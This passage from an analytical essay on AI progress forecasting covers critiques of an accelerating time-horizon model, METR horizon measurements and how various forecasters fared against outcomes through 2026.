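A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still around the middle of 2026, because the formula makes each doubling faster than the last. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon 1,000 times longer than 15 minutes, or ten doublings. Reaching it takes 29 months from 15 minutes and 45 months from 15 nanoseconds, even though the second path requires about 46 doublings. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the extra doublings would have added 13 years.

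Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, first replied that the model was not insensitive to its starting point, because the median had moved a great deal, but later agreed that it behaved unreasonably when the horizon starts very low. The developers had chosen the probability of accelerating growth for the present horizon and would have made it much lower for a lower starting horizon. This is a fair defence against such an extreme test, which resembles feeding a trained network scrambled inputs unlike anything it has seen. But the accelerating curve also responds weakly to a realistic change. Starting from 5 minutes instead of 15 delays the superhuman coder by 2.4 months on that curve, compared with 7.1 months if the doubling time is constant.

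titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022 thanks to help from AI, whereas one of the developers had estimated 3 to 30 percent. And titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data. They were almost indistinguishable on the past, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a few months. Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but still defended a substantial chance of accelerating growth.

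### How the extrapolations fared

Caution about extrapolation can also lead to large errors. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast made that January, when the record time horizon was about 5 hours. The growth rate since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 was released with a horizon of about 12 hours (95 percent interval 5.3 to 66), and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Applying METR's faster doubling time of 131 days to the same starting point would have given 41 hours.

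Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most groups underestimated AI progress across 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
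|---|---|---|
| METR's 80 percent horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, in case growth slowed again, but it did not. Todd also blames thinking in percentage points, since on a steady logarithmic trend a jump from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20. That rule cannot hold near the top of a test, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent. Although the misses cover many questions, they are not independent evidence, because they all come from one 18-month period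 and the same acceleration would have made all the forecasts wrong.

Forecasts have also erred by expecting too much growth. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75 percent. The scenario had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. A persistence forecast would have missed by 2.5 points instead of 10.5.

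Whether progress on METR's 80 percent horizon kept up with the forecast depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the developers' model, but 0.66 times as fast as in their published curve, which contained an error. titotal had pointed out that the published curve did not come from the model.

METR's horizon may also be a poor measure of the real work AI can do, and METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the lengths of real tasks that AI handles at OpenAI and Google, at 80 percent success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, but Naam reports that the gap widened between June and October 2026, so at least at OpenAI the horizon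 for real work was growing more slowly than the extrapolated one.

The drift can also change, which the formula σ²(k + k²/n) does not allow for. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. If the time horizon had been growing by 0.70 doublings a quarter and sped up by the same factor, it would gain 5.4 doublings in six quarters at the low end and 12.6 at the high end, so the two forecast time horizons would differ by a factor of about 140.
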